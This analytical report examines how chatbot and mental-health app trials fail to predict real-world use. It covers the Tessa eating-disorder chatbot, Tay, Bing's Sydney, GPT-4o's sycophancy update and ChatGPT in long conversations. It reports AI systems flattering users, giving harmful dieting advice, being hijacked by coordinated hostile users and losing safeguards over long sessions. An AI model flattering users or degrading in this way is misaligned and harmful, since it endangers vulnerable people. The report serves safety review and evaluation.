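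Thirteen trials reported enough data to combine. The correlation between use and improvement was 0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21), so differences in use accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in how much people improved. When Linardon and colleagues assumed a correlation of zero in seven trials that had reported a non-significant result without giving the correlation, the combined correlation fell to 0.11.

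Even this small correlation may not mean that use causes improvement. The trials randomly assigned people to an app or a comparison group, but participants chose how much to use the app. Linardon and colleagues point out that people who are getting better may use it more because it seems to be working. Motivated people might both use the app and take other steps to recover, and people who are getting worse may stop using it. But *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* (2025) notes that some people leave because they have learned what they needed. Their leaving would hide some of the benefit of use. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

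The correlation is between use and average symptoms, so it can't show whether a drop in use would disable a safeguard that only a few people need. A weak correlation therefore shouldn't reassure a reviewer about safety.

### Routine care that keeps the support

Use and results don't always fall after release. Clinics in Sweden, Australia and several other countries offer internet therapy as a routine service, and their patients have often improved about as much as trial participants did. These clinics kept much of what the trials provided. Staff assess people before treatment, a therapist stays in regular contact, and someone reads the symptom questionnaires that patients fill in. The clinics dropped random assignment, which had neither kept patients using the program nor protected them.

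Clinics' results may still look somewhat better than they are, since patients who drop out often have no final score. But the results fit the earlier finding that far fewer people drop out of guided programs than unguided ones.

Results are similar in other kinds of care. *Implementation and real-world feasibility of a digital psoriasis self-management app* (2026) describes an app for a chronic skin disease that two hospitals built into their ordinary care. After 12 months, 58 percent of patients remained. But "sustained engagement" required only ten logins in a year, and a third of patients didn't reach that. In the British National Health Service, an evaluation of Limbic Care, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy, found attendance 42 percent higher and dropout 23 percent lower than with usual care, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features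 of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

A reviewer should ask what contact users will have after release and who will pay for it. The trial's usage figures are a reasonable forecast if a clinic will keep the assessments, the therapist and the questionnaires. If the program goes into an app store without them, the fourfold gap is a better starting point.

### Chatbots that people use more than the study did

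Studies of general and companion chatbots can instead underestimate use. In the four-week ChatGPT study, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. In June 2025, 10 percent of people using the ChatGPT app exceeded that, spending 30 minutes or more on it a day, up from 3 percent a year earlier, according to Apptopia's *NFLX, MSFT, Character AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen*.

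Apptopia, a company that tracks app use, has also estimated that the top tenth of ChatGPT users by time average 139 minutes a day. Its figures cover only the days when people open the app, and they include use for work. The top tenth of users of Claude, a rival chatbot, averaged 186 minutes, which Apptopia thinks is probably because people use it for their jobs. Spending three hours a day debugging software doesn't carry the same risk of emotional dependence as spending that time talking about loneliness.

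Surveys give a better idea of how many people use chatbots often. In February 2026, 24 percent of American adults used them daily, and 16 percent used them several times a day or more, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*. Faverio and Sidoti (2025) found in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* that about 3 in 10 American teenagers used them daily. Four percent of teenagers reported using them "almost constantly," according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

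Daily use for emotional support is much less common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 4 percent of a representative sample of 2,028 British adults used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Most people who had used AI for these purposes had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT. Another British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), asked about companion platforms. About 20 percent of respondents had tried one, and 7.6 percent of those used one daily, which is about 1.5 percent of the whole sample. At that rate, a million adults would include about 15,000 daily users.

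Estimates of how long people spend with companion chatbots conflict. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that the chief executive of Character.ai, whose users chat with fictional characters, has put the average at 80 minutes a day. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that visits to companion platforms lasted an average of 3.5 minutes, so someone would need about 23 visits to reach 80 minutes. The 3.5-minute figure covers many platforms and probably includes many people who looked once and left, while the 80-minute figure comes from an executive with a reason to make his product sound popular. A reviewer should ask the developer for the full distribution of use, because neither average shows how many people use the product very heavily.

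Many people who use companion chatbots also keep using them for a long time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, half of whom had already used it for more than a year. At a follow-up about a year later, 331 participants still used chatbots and 108 had stopped. Even if everyone the researchers lost track of had stopped, 28 percent would have continued for another year. These were established users, so new ones would be more likely to leave. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through less time spent with other people, but an observational study can't prove that the chatbot was the cause.

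A few heavy users can raise the expected harm well above a study's estimate. Suppose everyone in a study used a chatbot for 5 minutes a day, but after release 10 percent of people use it for 139 minutes a day and the rest still use it for 5. Average use rises to 18.4 minutes, and the heavy users account for three quarters of the total. If every minute carries the same risk, the expected harm per person is 3.7 times what the study found. If the risk per minute also grows with heavy use, as it might with dependence, the expected harm is even higher, by an amount that can't be estimated from the study.

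Reweighting can't correct for this, because the study had no such heavy users. Usage is also rising quickly. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* projected that time spent on generative AI apps worldwide would more than double in a year. Before release, a developer could study people who already use a similar chatbot for hours a day. It could also cap daily use at the highest level the study covered, although some people would move to a chatbot without a cap.

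## Check that the released version is the one that was tested

The calculations so far assume that people get the same product after release as in the study. With software, that assumption can easily be wrong, because a supplier can change the product overnight for every user at once. For example, a charity ended up offering a different version of Tessa, the eating disorder prevention chatbot, from the one researchers had tested.

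### How the researchers built and repaired Tessa

Tessa grew out of an online course that teaches young women to question the ideal of thinness. The course worked better with a human guide, but according to The Hospitalist (2022), guides spent more than 45 minutes with participants, which was too expensive to offer to large numbers of people. A team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, therefore turned the course into a chatbot. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, helped fund the work. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied and ran the software.

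The chatbot led each user through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order. Users could type whatever they liked, but the team had written the course's replies in advance. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how they found and fixed bad replies. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent the chatbot 52,129 comments. Seven team members divided up the transcripts every month and took anything that looked wrong to a weekly meeting. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours over six months.

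Many of the bad replies were praise the team had written for the answers it expected. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one said it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could remember feeling confident and offered to help them feel that way more often. Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, wrote "Don't eat" and was praised. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. It also used software that classified comments as positive, negative or unclear, so that Tessa could reply more gently to negative ones. But the new reply to "Don't eat" only thanked the user for thinking about the question and did nothing to discourage starvation.

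The team also had trouble with modules it had not written, which came with Cass's platform and could be triggered by certain words. When a user wrote that they were only hurting themselves with negative talk about their body, the crisis module asked whether they were thinking of suicide. The conversation then looped until the user left. The researchers switched off the triggers that the course didn't need and kept the crisis module.

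Some repairs caused new faults. In January 2020 the team added a reminder for people who had not entered a study ID, and afterwards some users could not stop the messages.

Reading the transcripts eventually helped. In the 26,305 comments received from March 10, 2020 onward, the reviewers found only a few minor errors. They may have missed some, because they had no fixed standard for a bad reply and didn't check whether they agreed with one another. Chan and colleagues recommended that developers keep reading transcripts even after they consider a program finished, because any later change could introduce a new problem.

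### What the trial showed

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the randomized trial. The researchers gave 352 women access to Tessa, put 348 on a waiting list and followed both groups for six months. They enrolled only women at high risk of an eating disorder and excluded anyone who screened positive for one.

The benefits were modest. Concerns about weight and shape fell 0.20 standard deviations more with Tessa than without it after three months, and 0.19 more after six. Overall symptoms of disordered eating were also lower after three months, but not after six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had accepted thinness as an ideal. After six months, the odds of staying free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group (95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

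That last result is some evidence of safety, since a chatbot that caused eating disorders in many women would have produced the opposite result. But it applies only to women who didn't have an eating disorder and who used a chatbot with prewritten replies. The trial was also too small to rule out uncommon harms. Even if none of the 352 women had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could be as high as 0.9 percent by the rule of three.

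NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said the trial had proved the system "helpful and safe," according to The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023). By then NEDA was no longer running the system the trial had tested.

### Who could use Tessa after release

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, but accounts differ on whom it was for. Just before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told The Hospitalist that NEDA would offer it to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at high risk. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reported that NEDA did not offer it to people it judged to have an eating disorder. If NEDA had such a rule, it didn't keep out everyone with an eating disorder. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reported that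 one user told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and still got dieting tips.

Most people who took NEDA's online screening test would not have qualified for the trial, which excluded people with a probable eating disorder. D'Adamo, Smolar and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence, characteristics, and correlates of probable avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder*, analyzed the answers of 50,082 American adults who took the test between January 2022 and January 2023. About 86 percent had a probable eating disorder, and only 9.6 percent were in the "at risk" group that the trial had studied. People who take a screening test are probably more worried about their eating than other visitors to the site, so the share with a probable eating disorder may have been lower among Tessa's users.

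### The upgrade and the dieting advice

Later in 2022, Cass added a generative AI feature to its chatbots to answer users' questions. Tessa could now produce replies that nobody had written or checked. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, called this part of a "systems upgrade" and said NEDA's contract allowed it, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*. Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA wasn't paying for the service, which may have left it with little say over updates.

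In May 2023, news reports that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa led many people to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. She asked how Tessa helped people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Morris's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (2023) reported that NEDA officials first called her account a lie. Then Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

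Doctors might give the same advice to someone who needs to lose weight for their health. A general filter for dangerous content would therefore probably let it through, even though it could seriously harm a person with anorexia.

Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged with Tessa over that holiday weekend, Thompson said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Many of these users were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower. But the count came from the company responsible, and nobody else has published a check of it.

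Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to NEDA, though she gave Gizmodo a figure of more than 2,500. Either way, the lack of complaints is weak evidence. NEDA had forwarded a complaint about Tessa's advice in October 2022, and someone with an eating disorder may welcome a calorie limit rather than report it.

### Who wrote the bad advice

It would be simplest to blame everything on generative AI, but the people involved describe several incidents with different causes.

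| When | Bad reply | Cass's account | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Praise for being underweight or not eating | None published | The researchers wrote these replies and replaced them |
| October 2022 | Choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips | Prewritten, not generative | The researchers say they did not write it |
| Early 2023 | Not disclosed | Generative; fixed after NEDA reported it | Thompson says she doesn't know which incident this was |
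| May 2023 | Lose weight and limit calories | Cass had added a generative feature, as the contract allowed | The researchers say it was not in their program; NEDA says it didn't know about the feature |

The May advice was very probably written by generative AI. KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* reported that Fitzsimmons-Craft looked at Maxwell's conversation and suspected that someone had turned on "some ChatGPT-like functionality." Rauws defended the advice by pointing out that the generated answers carried disclaimers and that this one recommended seeing a healthcare provider.

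The snack advice is harder to explain. Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft could both be right if the line came from material Cass had written for another purpose. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions that a health system had customized Tess, Cass's general chatbot, to support weight management in adolescents with symptoms of prediabetes. Advice to swap chips for fruit would suit those adolescents. Nobody has shown that the line came from that version, but the researchers had already seen the platform's shared modules interrupt their course.

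Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the researchers' version used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' comments. This correction is fair, but it doesn't explain the events of May, because the algorithm couldn't generate a calorie limit. It could pick the wrong prewritten reply, which might be how some users got praise they shouldn't have.

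Confirming that the released version is the one that was tested would require a log of which component produced each reply and which version was running at the time. A reviewer should ask for this log before release, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Which study conditions survived

| Study condition | After release | What its loss explains |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten replies only | Lost in 2022 | Almost certainly the May 2023 advice; not the snack advice, if Cass is right |
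| Researchers control the content | Lost; Fitzsimmons-Craft was not involved in later development | Why no eating disorder specialist checked the new feature |
| Monthly reading of transcripts | No sign that it continued | Why outsiders found the problem first |
| No one with an eating disorder | Lost in practice | Why the advice could reach the people it endangered most |
| Set conversations in a fixed order | Partly lost; the course remained, but users could also ask open questions | How users got onto dieting |
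| Crisis module | No reported change | Nothing |

The first loss probably did the most damage, because a chatbot limited to the researchers' replies could not have given Maxwell a calorie target. But reading transcripts might have limited the harm. Each reviewer used to read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month. If 1 line in 1,000 was unhealthy, one reviewer's monthly batch of 4,500 lines would have had about a 99 percent chance of containing at least one. If ordinary users got bad advice only a tenth as often, seven batches would have had about a 96 percent chance of including some. These chances are somewhat too high, because bad replies tend to come in the same conversation. Even so, a few months of reading would probably have exposed the new feature well before May 2023.

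Cass seems to have relied on user complaints instead. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that when users pointed out flaws, the company could fix them in less than an hour. However, this process doesn't address flaws that users don't report.

### How to compare two versions

A reviewer should first find out exactly what the study tested, which may be more than one version. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* reports a suspected update to one commercial chatbot, Claude, whose replies became friendlier and more sophisticated during data collection. If a product changed during a study, the reviewer should ask for separate results from before and after each change.

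The next step is to ask the supplier what is running now. The organization offering the product may not know. Thompson said NEDA believed Tessa was still the original closed system, and her staff were still telling reporters that it "can't go off script." The supplier should answer in writing for each component below.

| Component | What to compare | Example of a change that matters |
|---|---|---|
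| Model | Exact version, and whether it selects replies or generates them | A feature that generates answers to open questions |
| Instructions | Full text of the standing instructions given to the model | Someone deletes a rule against discussing calories |
| Reference material | Scripts, documents and shared modules that replies can draw on | Weight-loss material written for other users |
| Filters | What they block in users' messages and in replies | A specialist filter gives way to a general one that permits dieting tips |
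| Risk thresholds | The score at which software treats a message as dangerous | A higher threshold, to reduce false alarms |
| Crisis route | Who gets the alert, at what hours and how fast they respond | Alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads at night |
| Interface | Sign-up questions, warnings, buttons or free text, time limits | An open text box replaces a fixed menu |
| Supplier's right to update | Notice, approval and the ability to return to an old version | The supplier may add features without asking |

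Small changes in the middle of this list can have large effects. Suppose software catches 90 percent of messages about suicide, and the supplier raises the threshold because staff are tired of false alarms. If the software now catches 70 percent, it misses three times as many messages as before, although the model and its replies are the same.

The comparison should include whether the supplier has the right to update the system, because an update can make the other answers out of date. For instance, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed how ChatGPT behaved for people who had not requested it.

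The reviewer should then test both versions, since written answers can be wrong. For a chatbot with prewritten replies, software can easily compare every outgoing message with the approved list, allowing for details such as the user's name, and report any that isn't on it. This check would have caught Tessa's first generated answer.

A generative chatbot's replies will differ even if nothing has changed, so the reviewer has to compare how often each version replies badly. An efficient way is to send both versions the same messages and have clinicians judge the replies without knowing which version produced them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 messages, both versions reply badly to 6, only the old version replies badly to 4, and only the new one to 16. The 6 shared failures can't show which version is worse, so the comparison depends on the other 20. If the versions were equally good, each of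 those 20 failures would be equally likely to come from either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, would then be about 1.2 percent, so the new version is probably worse.

The test messages need to resemble what real users write, including the kinds of people the study excluded. They should also include long conversations and questions outside the product's purpose. Testing Tessa with a thousand messages about self-esteem would not have revealed that it could recommend a calorie deficit.

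### Predetermined change control plans

American regulators have a formal way to handle updates to medical devices. In a predetermined change control plan, a maker agrees in advance with FDA which changes it may make to a device and how it will test each one. It can then make those changes without applying again each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

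- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects, including new risks.

For example, the maker of a cleared mental health app might plan to retrain its crisis detector twice a year. The plan could require each new detector to catch at least 95 percent of 500 test messages that clinicians have labeled as dangerous, without performing worse for any age group. The plan should also state how certain the maker must be that the detector's true rate meets the requirement. A detector that catches 475 of the 500 scores exactly 95 percent, but its true rate could be as low as about 93 percent.

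FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, which can be a 510(k), a premarket approval application or a De Novo request (for new types of device with low to moderate risk). Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that FDA must still review any such change outside the plan.

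FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, according to FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft that extends them to devices without AI. FDA finished its guidance for AI devices in December 2024, adding a section on version tracking, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists. The current edition dates from August 2025. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, notes that the guidance is not legally enforceable, so a maker may propose another way to meet the law. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version of the guidance for other devices.

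Most manufacturers of AI devices did not have one of these plans between 2023 and 2025, according to a research letter in JAMA Health Forum described by RAPS. One reason may be that many of these devices don't change much. Healthcare Dive reported that those on the market had "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after release unless the maker updates them.

The rules for medical devices that use generative AI are less settled. In a discussion paper published in August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach. RAPS's *GenAI* reported in November that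 FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing views.

A change control plan would probably not have prevented Tessa's failure. None of the accounts mentions FDA clearance, and a product that FDA doesn't review has no such plan to follow. The move from prewritten to generated replies would also be hard to cover in such a plan, because the maker has to specify in advance what will change and how to show that it is safe.

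But a charity or clinic can put similar terms into its contract with a supplier. It could list the changes the supplier may make alone, the tests for each, and the changes that need written approval. It could also require notice of every update. Such a contract would have left NEDA and Cass with much less to dispute.

### What a change should trigger

After any change, the easiest response is to repeat the tests from before release. This is enough when the change is a corrected sentence or a new picture, and automated tests can finish in hours. The developer should rerun all the tests, including those for parts that nobody meant to change. During Tessa's development, testing only the new reminder could have shown that it worked even though people were unable to unsubscribe.

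Repeated tests can't show how people will respond to the new version. If the supplier replaces the model, people may confide in it more, use it for longer or ask it different things. The developer can find out by giving the new version to a few hundred users while staff read the conversations. The developer also needs to count what the staff do, as in the original study. The trial takes weeks instead of years and catches common problems, but a few hundred users are too few to rule out rare ones.

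A new trial makes sense when a change undermines the reasons for relying on the old one. Adding a generative feature to Tessa did this, because the trial had tested a fixed set of replies. So did offering Tessa to people who already had eating disorders, even with the original replies, because some of those replies might affect them differently. Sharp and colleagues go further, saying that nobody should assume an AI chatbot's results will hold after a software upgrade. That is the right starting point, but tests or a small supervised release can often supply the missing evidence.

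The main argument against requiring trials more often is that trials are slow. Tessa's researchers finished collecting their development transcripts in May 2020 and published the trial in December 2021. A language model supplier may replace its model several times in that time, so a developer who ran a full trial for every update might always be testing an obsolete version. Strict rules can also delay safety improvements, and nobody should wait for a trial before stopping a chatbot from telling people with anorexia to cut calories.

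In an emergency like that, the developer can switch off the faulty feature or go back to the tested version while it works on a proper repair. To go back, it must have kept a working copy of the tested version. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the contract should also require the supplier to keep the old model available.

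## What earlier chatbot releases show about laboratory testing

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. Microsoft's Tay and Bing chatbots, and ChatGPT in very long conversations, also failed in ways that their makers' tests had missed. People could talk to all of these chatbots about almost anything.

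The makers mostly tested their chatbots by running prepared questions through them and having staff or small groups of users try them. None of these tests was a clinical study, but they had study conditions too. Testers tend to be cooperative, their conversations tend to be short, and the maker chooses what to measure. For each failure, one of these conditions explains much of what went wrong.

### Tay meets hostile users

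Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft had already run large user studies, stress-tested Tay and added filters, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Within hours, Tay was repeating racist messages that users had fed it, and then it began producing its own. The messages were public, so Microsoft found out almost immediately. It withdrew Tay within a day and apologized.

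The main change was in the users, some of whom worked together to make Tay say offensive things. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, said the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack."

Researchers can't use a study of cooperative users to estimate how often a chatbot will give offensive replies to hostile ones. Even if ordinary messages almost never lead to an offensive reply, a hostile user who finds one that does can send it again and share it with thousands of others. Nearly every message from that group might then get an offensive reply.

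Microsoft had also released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. About 40 million people used it, and its popularity encouraged Microsoft to launch Tay. If none of those people had managed to hijack XiaoIce, the rule of three would put the risk below about 1 in 13 million per user. That estimate applies only to people like XiaoIce's users. If they included no organized group of attackers, XiaoIce's record would provide no evidence about what such a group could do.

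### Bing chat's long sessions

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of people in more than 169 countries. Some of them soon got strange or hostile replies. The best-known case was a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, its old code name.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reviewed the Bing chatbot's first week and reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, it could become repetitive or reply in a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours, and many were using the chatbot for "social entertainment," which Microsoft admitted it hadn't fully envisioned.

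About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited people to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In its next post in the series *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reported that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It said in a later update that it had opened the preview to outsiders because internal testing would not typically find such long sessions.

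Ordinary internal testing might well miss faults that appear only in long conversations, but testers could easily have run long sessions on purpose. Suppose that 1 in 20 conversations of 50 or more messages goes badly wrong, and that shorter ones never do. In a test of 1,000 typical conversations, only about 10 will be that long, so the chance of seeing the fault is about 40 percent. A test of 100 long conversations has a 99 percent chance of finding it. Testers should therefore spend much more of their time on long conversations than ordinary users do.

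Microsoft had also tested earlier versions with the public. A company executive wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type," according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. One may have been a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, about eleven weeks before the launch. The user said the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were real, but found them similar to those users reported in February.

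Even if no one had complained, the Indian tests would have been weak evidence about the new Bing, because they began in late 2020 and used earlier models than the one released. Microsoft also seems to have treated a lack of complaints as a sign that nothing was wrong, as happened with Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot.

The five-turn limit was a sensible emergency measure because it kept people within the range where the chatbot behaved well. It also made the chatbot less useful, and many users asked for longer sessions. Microsoft later raised the limit to 30 turns. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, wrote in September 2023 that "nobody hits 30." He may have meant almost nobody. If 1 in 1,000 sessions reached the limit, a million sessions would include 1,000 that did.

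### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

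After a model's initial training, OpenAI adjusts it through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and newer data, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

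OpenAI then tested the combined update in several ways.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared questions | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Small trial with real users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and amount of use | Users seemed to like the update |
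| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers had not named sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against the good results from the other tests and released the update because the users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

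A bigger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. Suppose that 55 percent of people prefer the flattering reply when they see two side by side. The flattering version then has about an 82 percent chance of winning a majority of 100 comparisons, and a chance above 99.9 percent with 1,000. The larger trial measures preferences more accurately, but it also makes a company that releases whatever wins more likely to release the flattering version. Training on users' approval and then testing for it makes this worse, because the fault that the training produced also raises the test score.

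OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and watched early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

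OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would let behavioral problems, such as deception or a bad personality, block a release. It also promised to give expert testers more influence, even when their concerns are hard to measure. This seems right, but how much influence they should have is unclear. OpenAI did not report how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease before this one was weak evidence. Even then, finding out what bothered them would have delayed the release by only a few days.

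### ChatGPT in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a problem that resembled Bing's but had more serious consequences. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer many messages later that its training should have prevented.

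ChatGPT also had automated guardrails, programs that check messages for risk and block, replace or escalate them. OpenAI said these sometimes failed to block a reply because they rated it as less serious than it was.

A long conversation is riskier even if the safeguards never weaken, because the small risk in each message adds up. If a chatbot handles 99 percent of messages about suicide well, someone who sends 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one bad reply. If the safeguards also weaken, the risk rises faster. A tester can separate the two effects by comparing failure rates per message early and late in the same conversations.

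OpenAI did not say how long its earlier test conversations had been. But in early 2026 it described tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health as new, so it probably hadn't tested them much before. It also didn't say when it first noticed the problem, only that it had learned about it over time. By August 2025, ChatGPT had been public for almost three years. Microsoft had reported trouble with long Bing sessions two and a half years earlier, which gave other chatbot makers good reason to test long conversations.

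The problem is harder to notice than Tay's or the flattery because the conversations are private, dangerous ones are a small share of the total, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to report it to the company. Users also had less human backup than in a study such as the Therabot trial, where staff read every reply and contacted participants. When OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2025, it mentioned human review only for users who were planning to harm someone else. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

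In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would add parental controls and send sensitive conversations to models that reason before replying. In October, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of what the company wanted. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the model was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

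### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published its August statement on the same day that the parents of Adam Raine sued it. Adam, a California high school student, had died by suicide that spring at 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against OpenAI.

One user's parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach." They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, as Fortune (2025) reported. If that is true, a laboratory test that only checked whether the software recognized dangerous messages would have missed its failure to end the conversations.

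OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 court answer, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he began using it. Bloomberg Law reported the filing in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both sides' claims could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give a dangerous reply, so the number of good replies doesn't show whether the safeguards failed. A person's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that the chatbot caused their death. But many mental health trials exclude people with such thoughts, and a product open to everyone needs to be safe for them too.

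The court has not yet ruled on what caused Adam's death. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined the case with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT, despite the Raine family's opposition, and paused them all until a judge could take charge. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

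OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. The families argue that some of its design features, such as encouraging emotional closeness, are defects. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

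OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a reviewer can treat this as established for now. The claim that this weakening contributed to Adam's death is still an allegation.

### Carrying warnings from one conversation to the next

Danger can also build up over several conversations. Someone might describe feeling hopeless on Monday and, in a new conversation on Thursday, ask a question that looks harmless by itself. If the chatbot can't use anything from Monday, it has no information that would call for a more careful answer.

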